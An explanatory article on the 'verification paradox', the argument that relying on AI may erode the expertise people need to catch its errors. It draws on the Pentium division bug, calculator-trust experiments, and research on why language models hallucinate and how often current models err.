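# The verification paradox: checking unreliable AI output with skills that reliance on AI may erode

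## What is the verification paradox?

The verification paradox is the argument that the more people rely on artificial intelligence (AI) for skilled work, the worse they may become at noticing its mistakes. It applies above all to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write essays, legal briefs, proofs and computer code on request. Language models make mistakes, so somebody has to check their output. Checking takes skill, and people keep that skill by doing the kind of work the model now does for them.

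Verification here means finding out whether a given output is correct, by any method. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models produce wrong output often enough that somebody has to check it.
2. Catching the errors takes expertise, meaning the knowledge and practised skill of the particular field. Skill in using AI tools is something else.
3. People gain and keep expertise through practice.
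4. Reliance on AI, which means letting it do the work or accepting its output instead of doing or judging the work oneself, takes that practice away.

Conclusion: reliance weakens the check that makes reliance safe.

The verification paradox is a loop that runs over months or years. It isn't strictly a paradox, because its premises don't contradict one another. The loop breaks if any premise fails. For example, errors might become so rare that nobody needs to look for them, a machine might do the checking, or people might practice the skills elsewhere.

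The first premise has plenty of support, at least in some fields. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested leading models on Indian contract law. They performed confidently on settled principles, but their rate of high-confidence errors peaked at 31.7 percent on recent changes to the statutes. Because the models were confident when they were wrong, their confidence did not help a reader choose which answers to check, though already knowing that the law had changed did.

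The third premise contains two claims that need separate evidence. One is that practice prevents skill decay, the loss of a skill a person once had. The other is that practice, along with feedback, produces skill formation, the gaining of a new skill. A senior lawyer who hands her drafting to a model risks skill decay, while a trainee who does the same may never acquire the skill. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes how a junior attorney learns the structure of contracts by drafting them, reading precedent, making mistakes and revising, and infers that a junior who outsources the drafting will be unable to evaluate what the AI drafts. That is plausible, but an account of how lawyers learn is weaker evidence than a test of what they can do.

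### Who has stated it, and under what names

The worry is older than language models. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a closely related argument about industrial automation. The version about AI has several names.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls this the "paradox of supervision". In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) explains that using Claude effectively requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that may atrophy from overusing AI. In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer explained that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading a lot of documentation and code that doesn't bear on the problem but helps build a picture of how the system works, and that this picture doesn't form when Claude goes straight to the problem. Another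 engineer was less concerned about losing the ability to write code than about losing the ability to use AI safely.

Others in the same interviews disagreed. One admitted that their skills were atrophying but thought they would come back if needed. Another found that testing ideas faster had sped up learning in some areas. The first reply is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that engineers with faded skills will notice when they need to recover them. The interviewees also worked for the company that sells the tool, did not answer anonymously, and may have volunteered because they had strong views. The study shows that experienced engineers take the argument seriously, but it did not test whether any of them had become worse at reviewing code.

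*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum article that gives its author's views and not the Forum's, makes the argument most directly: quality assurance requires expertise, expertise comes from practice, and the AI system has taken over the practice. The article focuses on law. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a regulation can guarantee only that a person is able to intervene, not that they can tell when to. The article also claims that better AI can weaken oversight. That may well be true, but a better system also leaves fewer errors for a weakened overseer to miss, so weaker oversight need not mean more harm.

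Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with some autonomy, and summarize it as "oversight degrades the overseer". Osano (2026), writing about mathematics teaching in *Ascertaining Learning*, calls the paradox the "verification instability". Two related terms differ slightly in scope. Christopher Cotton and Lydia Scholle-Cotton's "AI expertise paradox", described in Queen's University's *When AI agents are too smart for our own good*, concerns students and early-career workers. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* covers the loss of skill in general, whether or not the skill is needed for checking.

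Some writers use "verification paradox" for a different point, that checking takes up the time AI saves. Yuvaraj (2025) argues this about legal practice in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, and Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* shortens his phrase to "verification paradox". Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, use the same term for a pattern in a small survey at a German institute. Respondents relied on AI most for difficult problems, but their confidence that they could prove an answer correct declined on difficult and complex problems. The survey had 21 to 36 people in each of three waves and no comparison group, so it can't show that using AI caused the decline.

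### Four ways to check an answer

How much expertise checking takes depends on how the checker goes about it. There are roughly four ways.

The checker can redo the work and compare results. This takes all the skill needed to produce the answer and gives the checker some practice, but it loses most of the benefit of the tool.

The checker can compare the answer with an independent source, such as a statute book, a database or a colleague. The hard part is ensuring that the source is independent. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a human reviewer and a second AI model may both rely on the same incorrect reference material, in which case their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct.

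The checker can test the output. A student who could not have solved a differential equation can still substitute the proposed solution into it and see whether the two sides agree. A programmer can run code on inputs whose correct results she knows. But a test checks only particular conditions, and somebody has to know what a correct output must satisfy before choosing the test.

The checker can also judge whether the answer looks right. Sometimes this takes only basic knowledge, such as that a probability can't exceed 1, but judging an essay or a proof takes a great deal of skill. Osano cites research in which undergraduates judged whether a purported proof proved its theorem. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on format, use of symbols or apparent authority instead of the logic. A language model can reproduce all of those features in a proof that fails.

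A single legal document can need both easy and hard checks. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) recounts that when courts began to sanction lawyers for filing briefs with invented cases, the lawyers repeatedly claimed that they hadn't known an AI could fabricate, or that they had taken the tool for the equivalent of a legal database. Catching an invented citation takes no legal training, because anyone with access to a database can look the case up. But Above the Law notes that a checker must also find out whether a real case supports the claim the brief attaches to it, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) lists other tasks that a lawyer faces with an AI draft, including checking whether a quotation is faithful, whether an argument overstates its authority and whether the analysis is sound.

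Suppose a brief cites a real case and quotes it accurately, but the decision depended on a fact that is missing from the present dispute. The brief would pass every citation check, and only someone who understands why the court decided as it did would see the flaw. Engineers encounter the same problem in code. One of Anthropic's security engineers described a proposal from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of idea that a talented junior engineer might offer and that a reviewer needs experience to reject.

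So how far the second premise holds depends on the task. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), on AI in social science, claims that "verification requires the same expertise as production". The differential equation is a counterexample. Osano more carefully separates bounded checks, which confirm an answer with little effort and without reconstructing it, from unbounded ones, such as deciding whether a model of population growth is the right one, which take nearly all the competence needed to do the work. He adds that AI is most useful for jobs without a bounded check. That is too sweeping, since Anthropic's engineers reported that they prefer to delegate tasks whose results they can easily verify. But the paradox applies in full when people delegate open-ended work.

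### Measuring how well someone checks

A claim that a person has become worse at checking AI output requires a measure of how well they check. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 answers from a language model, 100 wrong and 100 correct, without knowing which are which. She flags 60 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones as wrong. Her detection rate, the share of wrong answers she flags, is 60 percent. Her false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers she flags, is 10 percent.

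The detection rate can't serve as a score by itself, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect one. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", uses both rates:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, which has its average at 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. For any share, z gives the point that has that share of the curve to its left. Half of the curve lies to the left of 0, so z(0.50) is 0. For this reviewer z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so

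d′ = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.53.

The formula comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from noise. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems. In this theory, each answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. The amounts for correct answers form one bell curve, and the amounts for wrong answers form another, equally wide and centred further to the right. She flags an answer when her suspicion passes a threshold. Since she flags 10 percent of the correct answers, the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. Since she flags 60 percent of the wrong ones, it is 0.25 standard deviations below the centre of theirs. The distance between the two centres, d′, is therefore 1.53 standard deviations.

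d′ measures how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from correct ones, separately from how ready she is to object. If she lowered her threshold until she flagged 30 of the 100 correct answers, she would catch about 84 of the wrong ones, and d′ would still be 1.53. A reviewer who flagged 60 wrong answers and 60 correct ones would have a d′ of 0, no better than guessing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives this separation as the reason for using signal detection theory to study people who work with AI advice.

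Small tests give only rough estimates of d′. For a reviewer who catches half of the errors with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases has a standard error of about 0.25 in d′. Two tests of a person whose skill hasn't changed could easily differ by 0.3, so a test of this size would miss a slow decline. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. Where natural errors are too rare to fill a test, testers can plant errors in material they know to be correct, but the result then applies only to the types of error they planted.

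### Three failures that look alike

Lack of knowledge is only one reason a human checker might miss a wrong answer. Gan and Gan distinguish a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated from one who defers to the tool and from an expert who has not followed the current situation. All three let errors through, but they need different help.

A checker who lacks the skill will miss the error even when working alone with the whole file and plenty of time. The skill may have decayed or never formed. This is the failure the paradox predicts, and it is hard to notice in oneself. Osano cites work that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence that they had understood technical material and their measured understanding.

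People can also miss an AI's errors by deferring to it, even when they have the skill to catch them. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI that is nearly always right may, by the hundredth scan, be confirming its findings instead of examining the images, and so miss a tumour she would have spotted on her own. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without looking at other evidence. According to the research that Gan and Gan review, experts show it too, and training or instructions have not prevented it.

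An engineer supervising an AI agent may also miss an error because she doesn't know what state the system is in. Suppose the agent has changed forty files since she last looked. She could have written any of them, and she is suspicious enough of its work, but she can't see that the next change breaks something. Time and a clear record of the changes would help her more than a refresher course.

Testing can distinguish these cases. Someone who scores a low d′ on self-contained problems without the AI lacks the skill. Someone who scores well alone but worse when shown the AI's wrong verdicts is deferring to the AI. If a person does well under both conditions but still misses errors in live work, losing track is the more likely explanation, though haste or a badly designed interface could also cause the misses.

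Over time, deference can also lead to a lack of skill. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes that people learn to judge for themselves through the checks they carry out, so they may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know makes mistakes, even if a correct explanation follows every verdict. The proposal is a theoretical model with a simulation, and it still needs testing on people. If the theory is right, a radiologist who spends years accepting the AI's verdicts will eventually miss the tumour when working without the AI too.

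## Why can people stop checking calculators?

Calculators are the obvious counterexample to the verification paradox. People rely on them almost completely and very few redo the sums by hand, yet little seems to go wrong as a result.

People can stop checking calculators partly because a calculator's job has an exact specification, which is a statement of what a correct output must satisfy. For example, 6,766 divided by 12 has one right answer, to however many digits the display holds. A calculator also gives the same answer every time, so a test it passes today is still valid next year, and anyone who finds an error can show it to somebody else. Errors are also so rare that looking for them is a waste of time. If one answer in nine billion were wrong and each check took ten seconds, a person would need about 2,900 years of nonstop checking, on average, to find an error.

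Engineers had to build that reliability, and their best-known failure was in a computer processor, which does the same arithmetic as a calculator but much faster.

### The Pentium division bug

In 1993, Intel released the Pentium processor, which had a new, faster way of dividing. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructs the method from a microscope examination of the chip. The Pentium did long division much as children do on paper, but in base four, and it picked each digit of the answer from a table of 2,048 cells. The method allows negative digits, so the next digit can correct a pick that is slightly wrong. In base ten, for example, if the first digit of 29 comes out as 3, the next can be −1, and 30 − 1 is still 29. But the method can't recover from a 0 where a 2 belongs, and five cells in the table contained a 0 instead of a 2.

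Intel blamed a faulty script for the missing table entries. According to the 2024 analysis, a mathematical mistake about where one region of the table ends left out 16 entries, 11 of them harmless. The chip reached the other five only after a rare run of carries in several steps of the same division, so about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong.

Intel's testers found a division fault in the Pentium chip in May 1994. The company considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. That autumn Thomas Nicely, a number theorist, was adding up the reciprocals of a large collection of prime numbers. According to *The Pentium Problem*, his total differed significantly from the theoretical value, and the same program gave the right result on a computer with an older chip. He soon found that 1 divided by 824,633,702,441 came out wrong on three different Pentiums. Nicely needed both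 the theoretical value and the older chip for comparison because the error usually fell in the ninth or tenth digit, where nobody would notice it by eye.

Intel and IBM gave very different estimates of how often an ordinary user would run into the bug. For Intel, Sharangpani and Barton (1994), in *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*, assumed random inputs and 1,000 divisions a day, and estimated one error in about 27,000 years. IBM Research (1994) objected that people don't divide random numbers. When a computer subtracts 1.1 from 4.1, for example, it stores a result slightly below 3, because binary digits can't represent those decimals exactly. Divisors just below a whole number could trigger the bug. IBM estimated that one divisor in 1,000 was risky and that one numerator in 100,000 would then produce an error, or one bad division in 100 million. At that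 rate, a spreadsheet user who did 4.2 million divisions a day would get a wrong answer about every 24 days.

IBM sold a competing processor, and the 2024 analysis considers its examples contrived. The analysis mostly sides with Intel, since Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. But Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist who wasn't selling a processor, also found that Intel's figure depended on its assumption about inputs. In Stanford News Service's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, he put the rate anywhere from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand, depending on the program. I think the lasting lesson is Pratt's point that an error rate measured on one mix of problems may be badly wrong for another.

 

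The public reacted before the statisticians agreed. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on December 12, and a week later Intel offered to replace everyone's chip, at a cost to the company of $475 million. A trade editorial, *Intel's Handling of Bug Is Real Problem*, attributed the outcry largely to emotion, because "people expect their computers to do math right". Intel's rival AMD advertised that with its chips "You don't have to double check your math".

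The same two numbers gave the same wrong answer every time, so any owner could reproduce the fault at home, which made things worse for Intel. An earlier Intel chip, the 386, had a multiplication fault that came and went with temperature and voltage, and people soon forgot it.

### How chipmakers took over the checking

Formal verification proves in advance that a design will give the correct output for every input, using a specification written as mathematics. Harrison (2001), in *Formal verification of floating-point algorithms*, cited the Pentium bug as a reason for Intel's use of it. (Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation.)

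Testing alone can't show that a processor always calculates correctly, because there are too many possible inputs. Harrison (2003), in *Formal Verification at Intel*, counted 2^160 possible pairs of numbers for a single addition. A processor that tried 2.66 billion pairs a second would need more than 10^31 years to try them all.

A proof can cover them all because the specification is so short. Kaivola and Kohatsu, in *Proof Engineering in the Large*, described how they verified the divider of the Pentium 4. For a dividend N and a divisor D, the circuit's result W had to satisfy

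W = round(N / D),

where "round" means rounding to the required precision in the required way. The description of the circuit, by contrast, made a printout about an inch thick. Engineers broke the proof into steps, and a computer checked every step, down to the behaviour of the actual circuit design. The computer's strictness paid off when it exposed a hole in the rounding specification that had survived close human scrutiny for a long time.

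By 2009, Intel trusted formal verification enough to drop most conventional testing of the part of its Core i7 processor that carries out calculations, which handles more than 2,700 distinct internal instructions. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues) reports that the proofs took about twenty person-years. Three bugs still reached the first manufactured chips, the fewest for any major component, and Intel had to fix them before the design was ready for production. One was in logic that nobody had yet verified. The other two got through because a proof shows only that a circuit meets its specification. In one case the specification was incomplete, and in the other the circuit correctly followed a protocol that was itself wrong.

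Human designers had not become more careful. Harrison said in a 2003 talk that about 8,000 bugs were introduced during the design of the Pentium 4 and that close to 100 percent were caught before manufacture, so users saw almost none of them. AMD did similar work. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the AMD K5 Floating-Point* describes a change that AMD made to its square-root instruction as a result of Russinoff's proof.

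When users stopped checking arithmetic, the expertise needed to check it moved to a small number of specialists, whose work still isn't fully automatic. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) notes that automatic solvers get stuck on an operation that multiplies and adds in one step, so its proofs combine automatic checks with structured reasoning.

Formal verification covers a chip's design, but an individual chip can still have a manufacturing defect. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) warned that defective chips in data centres get past factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow. Some of these chips compute wrong results without warning. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites recent reports from Meta,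 Google and Alibaba that this still happens in production. Arithmetic is a little less dependable than most people assume, but data centre engineers check for these errors with checksums and repeated calculations, and spreadsheet users aren't expected to.

### What the user still has to check

A calculator that works perfectly computes only what the user enters. The user can press the wrong key or choose the wrong procedure, and the only clue may be an answer with the wrong size or sign.

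LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) give an example of the wrong procedure in *When calculators lie*. They asked 120 students to simplify −5.25². The square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative, about −27.56. Seven students got it right. Most of the others multiplied correctly on the calculator and then decided that the two minus signs cancelled out.

Some calculator answers are quick to check. If a calculator shows 648 for 6,766 divided by 12, the user can notice that 12 times 600 is already 7,200, so the answer must be below 600. LaCour and colleagues ran their experiments mainly to find out whether people notice such errors.

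### Students with a calculator that gave false answers

LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to give false answers to certain problems, to see whether students would catch these seeded errors. They told the students that they were helping to test a tutoring program. A student counted as suspicious on a problem if she retyped the whole calculation or entered the correct answer after seeing the false one.

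Half of the 240 undergraduates in Study 1 used a calculator that worked correctly. For the other half, the calculator added 15 percent to the answers to two of the six problems. It gave 60 instead of 52 for 1994 − 1942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 ÷ 12. Some students saw only numbers, while others saw word problems, such as one about the age of a grandmother born in 1942. For some students, the calculator also paused for four seconds before answering, in case the wait encouraged mental arithmetic.

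Study 2, with 120 students at another university, raised the inflation to 120 percent, so the grandmother's age came out as 114. It also added one problem whose answer had the wrong sign and another whose answer was 3 too high, so 0.5 × 0.9 came out as 3.45. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with 122 students and offered $5 gift cards to twelve of the top 15 percent of performers. The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator on each problem were suspicious.

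| Problem | Study 1 (15% added) | Study 2 (120% added) | Study 3 (120% added, with prize) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 | 20 of 94 (21%) | 53 of 87 (61%) | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 8 of 109 (7%) | 16 of 110 (15%) | 28 of 94 (30%) |
| −9 × −7, sign reversed | not asked | 42 of 72 (58%) | 29 of 75 (39%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9, shown as 3.45 | not asked | 26 of 99 (26%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts because two of those printed for Study 3 are wrong. LaCour and colleagues print 52.21 percent for 53 of 96 and 38.30 percent for 28 of 94. The second figure is the correct share for the 0.5 × 0.9 problem, so it may have been copied from the wrong line. Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019) reported that 47 percent of students did not question the age of 114, a figure that appears to be based on the first misprint.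 The counts give a share of 39 percent in Study 2 and 45 percent in Study 3.

Few students suspected the faulty calculator. Even when it inflated an answer by 120 percent in Study 2, giving about 1,240 for 6,766 ÷ 12, 94 of 110 students did nothing visible to question it. At the end of Study 1, only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator reported any suspicion. The false answers caused the suspicion that did occur, since almost nobody with an accurate calculator typed a problem in twice (under 2 percent did so on the subtraction).

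Students who scored higher on a separate 28-question numeracy test were more likely to show suspicion of the calculator in all three studies. In the statistical models, a student who scored five points higher had about 2.7 times the odds of showing suspicion in Study 1, 1.8 times in Study 2 and 3.3 times in Study 3. Putting a problem in a story had no detectable effect on suspicion in Study 1 but increased it in the other two, probably because students could see without arithmetic that 114 is an unlikely age. The four-second wait had no detectable effect.

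The prize did not make students more suspicious, but it did seem to make them try harder, since those in Study 3 scored higher on the numeracy test than those in the earlier studies. But a small chance of a $5 gift card is a weak incentive, and a nurse working out a dose might behave differently. The studies also gave each student at most four false answers, and the counts would miss any student who had doubts but didn't voice them.

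### Did calculators weaken the skill?

LaCour told Times Higher Education that students today have had less practice calculating by hand than earlier generations. His experiments did not test whether calculators had made anyone worse at arithmetic, but research in schools has tested this, with mostly reassuring results.

In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies comparing pupils who used calculators with pupils who did not. In every grade except the fourth, pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching did better on average at basic pencil-and-paper skills. In the fourth grade, at age nine or ten, sustained calculator use appeared to hold those skills back. Ellington combined 53 studies in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000) and 54 in a 2003 article. She found that pupils' skills improved when calculators were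 part of both the teaching and the tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but she found no general harm.

These results measure how well people do without the tool, so they bear directly on the fourth premise of the paradox, that reliance takes practice away. But the pupils in these studies were still being taught arithmetic and practicing it, so the results can't show what would happen to children who had only the calculator. LaCour and colleagues also cite later studies in which heavier calculator use is associated with weaker mathematical skill. The weaker skill could be the cause, since students who are weak at arithmetic have more reason to use a calculator.

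The school studies make it hard to argue that the students who accepted 60 for 1994 − 1942 had lost the ability to subtract, and a university student can do that subtraction on paper. Most of them did not check the answer. That habit is harmless with a real calculator, which would give 52, but it would be just as common if the machine were less reliable than its users supposed. People have been able to leave calculators unchecked mostly because the machines are reliable and other people verify them, not because users are alert. Anyone who cites calculators as a reason to stop checking a newer tool needs to show that its maker has verified it as Intel's engineers verified division.

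## How do language model errors differ from calculator errors?

Nobody has verified a language model the way Intel's engineers verified division, because no one can write an exact specification for answering whatever a person might ask. The Pentium's division errors came from a faulty table that Intel could correct, but a language model's false statements are an ordinary result of how its developers train and test it.

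### Why the wrong answers sound confident

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a large body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show that this leads to hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements, even if the text contains no errors. The model learns spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly, but no pattern determines a person's birthday. If the training text mentions someone's birthday once or never, the model will still complete a sentence about it with a plausible date, because it has processed thousands of other birthdays.

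Their proof turns a model that writes answers into a judge of answers. The judge accepts any answer to which the model gives a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. The test for the judge is half valid answers and half wrong ones picked at random. Any wrong answer that the judge accepts makes up at least twice as large a share of the model's own output as it does of this test. For valid answers that the judge rejects, the proof needs the model's probabilities to match the training text on average, which this kind of training encourages. The result, apart from correction terms that are usually small, is

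error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging.

A language model can't work out an unfamiliar birthday from a pattern, so it will often write a wrong one. For facts like this, the model's error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, a model after pretraining should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because each capital appears many times.

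Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but they also use scores on standard tests to choose between versions. Most popular tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost L points, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right exceeded L / (1 + L), which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 75 percent for a penalty of 3. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each test question. In November 2025, they asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none included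 a request for context.

The 2025 preprint of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI, drew objections. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that language models can only generate text, so incentives affect the style of their guesses but not the need to guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that some errors are unavoidable and that tests that penalize abstention add more.

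Experiments count against the stronger objection, since they show that models can learn to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate training rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify made-up microbe names and allowed them to answer "NA" for an unknown species. The small model gpt-5-nano answered "NA" 99.5 percent of the time, while llama-3.2-3b-instruct invented a classification for 92 percent of the names. But a model that abstains still leaves the question unanswered, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* states that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available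 answer.

### Where the comparison with a calculator breaks down

A calculator computes one defined function, so anyone can work out the correct output. People may have to agree on a standard before they can call a language model's output an error. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a verifier flagged 606 statements in answers about European heart-treatment guidelines. An audit found that 284 were real hallucinations and that the verifier was mistaken about 235. The other 87 resulted from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. Theoretical work can also use a standard other than truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework that Kalai and colleagues extended defines a fact as any statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates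 whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

Language models also usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes models giving incompatible answers to the same factual question on repeated runs. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a model may also be right when a user words a question one way and wrong when she words it another. The owner of a faulty Pentium could reproduce its wrong answer, but a user who gets a right answer from a language model can't assume that the next user will get it too.

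Variation between a language model's answers to the same question gives a checker one clue that an answer may be wrong. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two versions disagreed. Their published scores imply that GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered 44 percent of the questions wrongly without this procedure and 14 percent with it. Its share of correct answers also fell, from 49 to 42 percent. The remaining errors were mostly ones the model had made twice.

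Language models also make errors at different rates on tasks that look equally hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its flagship model scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets practical tasks on a computer's command line. Few people would predict the second score from the first. In *Relay-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half of what it scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both. This may be partly because Opus returned the fewest usable answers and refused one whole group of encoded problems.

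The theory explains some of this unevenness. How hard a question seems to a person has little to do with how often the answer appeared in the training text, and the user can't see that number. Models also miscount letters in words because they process text in chunks that often contain several letters. Misleading questions can cause errors by themselves. In *HalluScore* (2026), which used Arabic questions, confusing wording and false premises produced hallucinations in every model tested.

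Some calculator errors are visible without any arithmetic, such as a result that makes a grandmother 114 years old. A language model's errors are written as fluently as the correct sentences around them. This is probably because training removes errors that break a pattern, such as misspellings, but leaves those that fit one, such as a wrong birthday. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) warn that hallucinated text can be persuasive and suit its context while escaping conventional accuracy checks.

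### What a checker needs in order to see an error

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) classifies the errors in a language model's answers to scientists' questions about their own papers. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about nine papers and described what was wrong with the answers. The researchers sorted the problems into 20 patterns in seven categories. Ten more scientists from NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of experience, then wrote 120 questions and assessed the answers, first without a checklist and then with one based on the schema. The model was Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model far behind current ones, so the study is more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how common they are now.

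The schema sorts errors by what is wrong with the answer, while the table sorts five examples from the study by what a checker needs to notice the error.

| Error | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated source | The model cited page 13 of a ten-page article | The article |
| Wrong fact | The model gave differences of under 2 percent and up to 16 percent between sets of results, where the paper gave 1 to 14 percent | The paper, and enough knowledge to find the right figures |
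| Faulty step | The model took "BVI" in "BVI noise" to mean "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and based its explanation on that | Knowledge of the subject, because the explanation is consistent with its false start |
| Omission | Asked for an approach's main limitations, the model discussed computing costs and left out the exponential growth behind them | Knowledge of what a full answer would contain |
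| Misread question | Asked how diffractive optics are made, the model described their properties and uses | A clear idea of the question, and sometimes knowledge of the field |

Looking things up can help a reader catch a fabricated source or a wrong fact, but an omission gives the reader nothing to look up. One scientist worried that readers who hadn't studied a paper closely would never know that an answer had ignored an important section of it. When an answer misreads the question, some mistakes are easier to notice than others. If the question is how something is made and the answer describes its uses, anyone can see the mismatch. But when another scientist asked about the benefits of a crash-protection system in "nominal operation", the answer treated a crash as part of nominal operation. A reader would have to know that nominal operation excludes crashes to notice that mistake.

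People can miss errors that take little expertise to recognize. Before they had the checklist, all ten scientists noticed a misinterpretation of their work, and eight noticed an answer that missed the main point. Only one noticed false citation details, by chance, because the scientist's own name was wrong. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the paper's table, though its text names only five. The scientists had written the papers and could spot a misinterpretation from memory, but they would have to look up a page number to see that it was wrong. The counts show how many scientists mentioned each kind of error at least once, so they don't measure how often scientists detected the errors.

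Fabricated sources may also be a small part of the problem. In the cardiology audit, experts confirmed 59 distinct errors. Of these, 42 percent were wrong numerical thresholds, 24 percent misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, and 10 percent were fabricated attributions. A doctor could check the thresholds against the guideline, but she would have to check all of them, because nothing distinguishes the wrong ones from the correct ones.

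### How often current models err

Language model error rates depend heavily on the model and the task. *AgenticFinBench* (2026) used requests drawn from real financial work to test 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. At least one hallucinated claim appeared in 0.9 percent of responses from GPT-6 Astra, 3.0 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol in its best-ranked setup and 41.7 percent from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Across all 18 combinations, between 0.03 and 2.38 percent of individual claims were hallucinated, but a long response contains many claims. If each of 50 claims has an independent 1 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is about 40 percent.

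The benchmark counts only claims that had no support in the record of the system's work and that outside evidence refuted, so it understates the total number of errors. Outside evidence confirmed another 14.8 percent of Astra's claims, but that record had no support for them, so anyone checking them would have to find the evidence from scratch.

Models do worse at reading charts. In *Code-Interactive Visual Reasoning for Financial Candlestick Understanding* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 1,200 questions about charts of market prices, and 16.7 percent of its answers relied on a claim that was fabricated or contradicted by the evidence. That figure excludes answers that were wrong for other reasons. It is less reliable than one from human experts because another model, GPT-5.6, judged the answers and the paper was promoting its own competing system.

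Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a May 2026 study of five models, found that invented names made up between 3.63 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages mentioned. Models also get obscure facts wrong. Claude Mythos Preview incorrectly answered 12.1 percent of factual questions drawn from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, the lowest error rate of the models compared, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's results.

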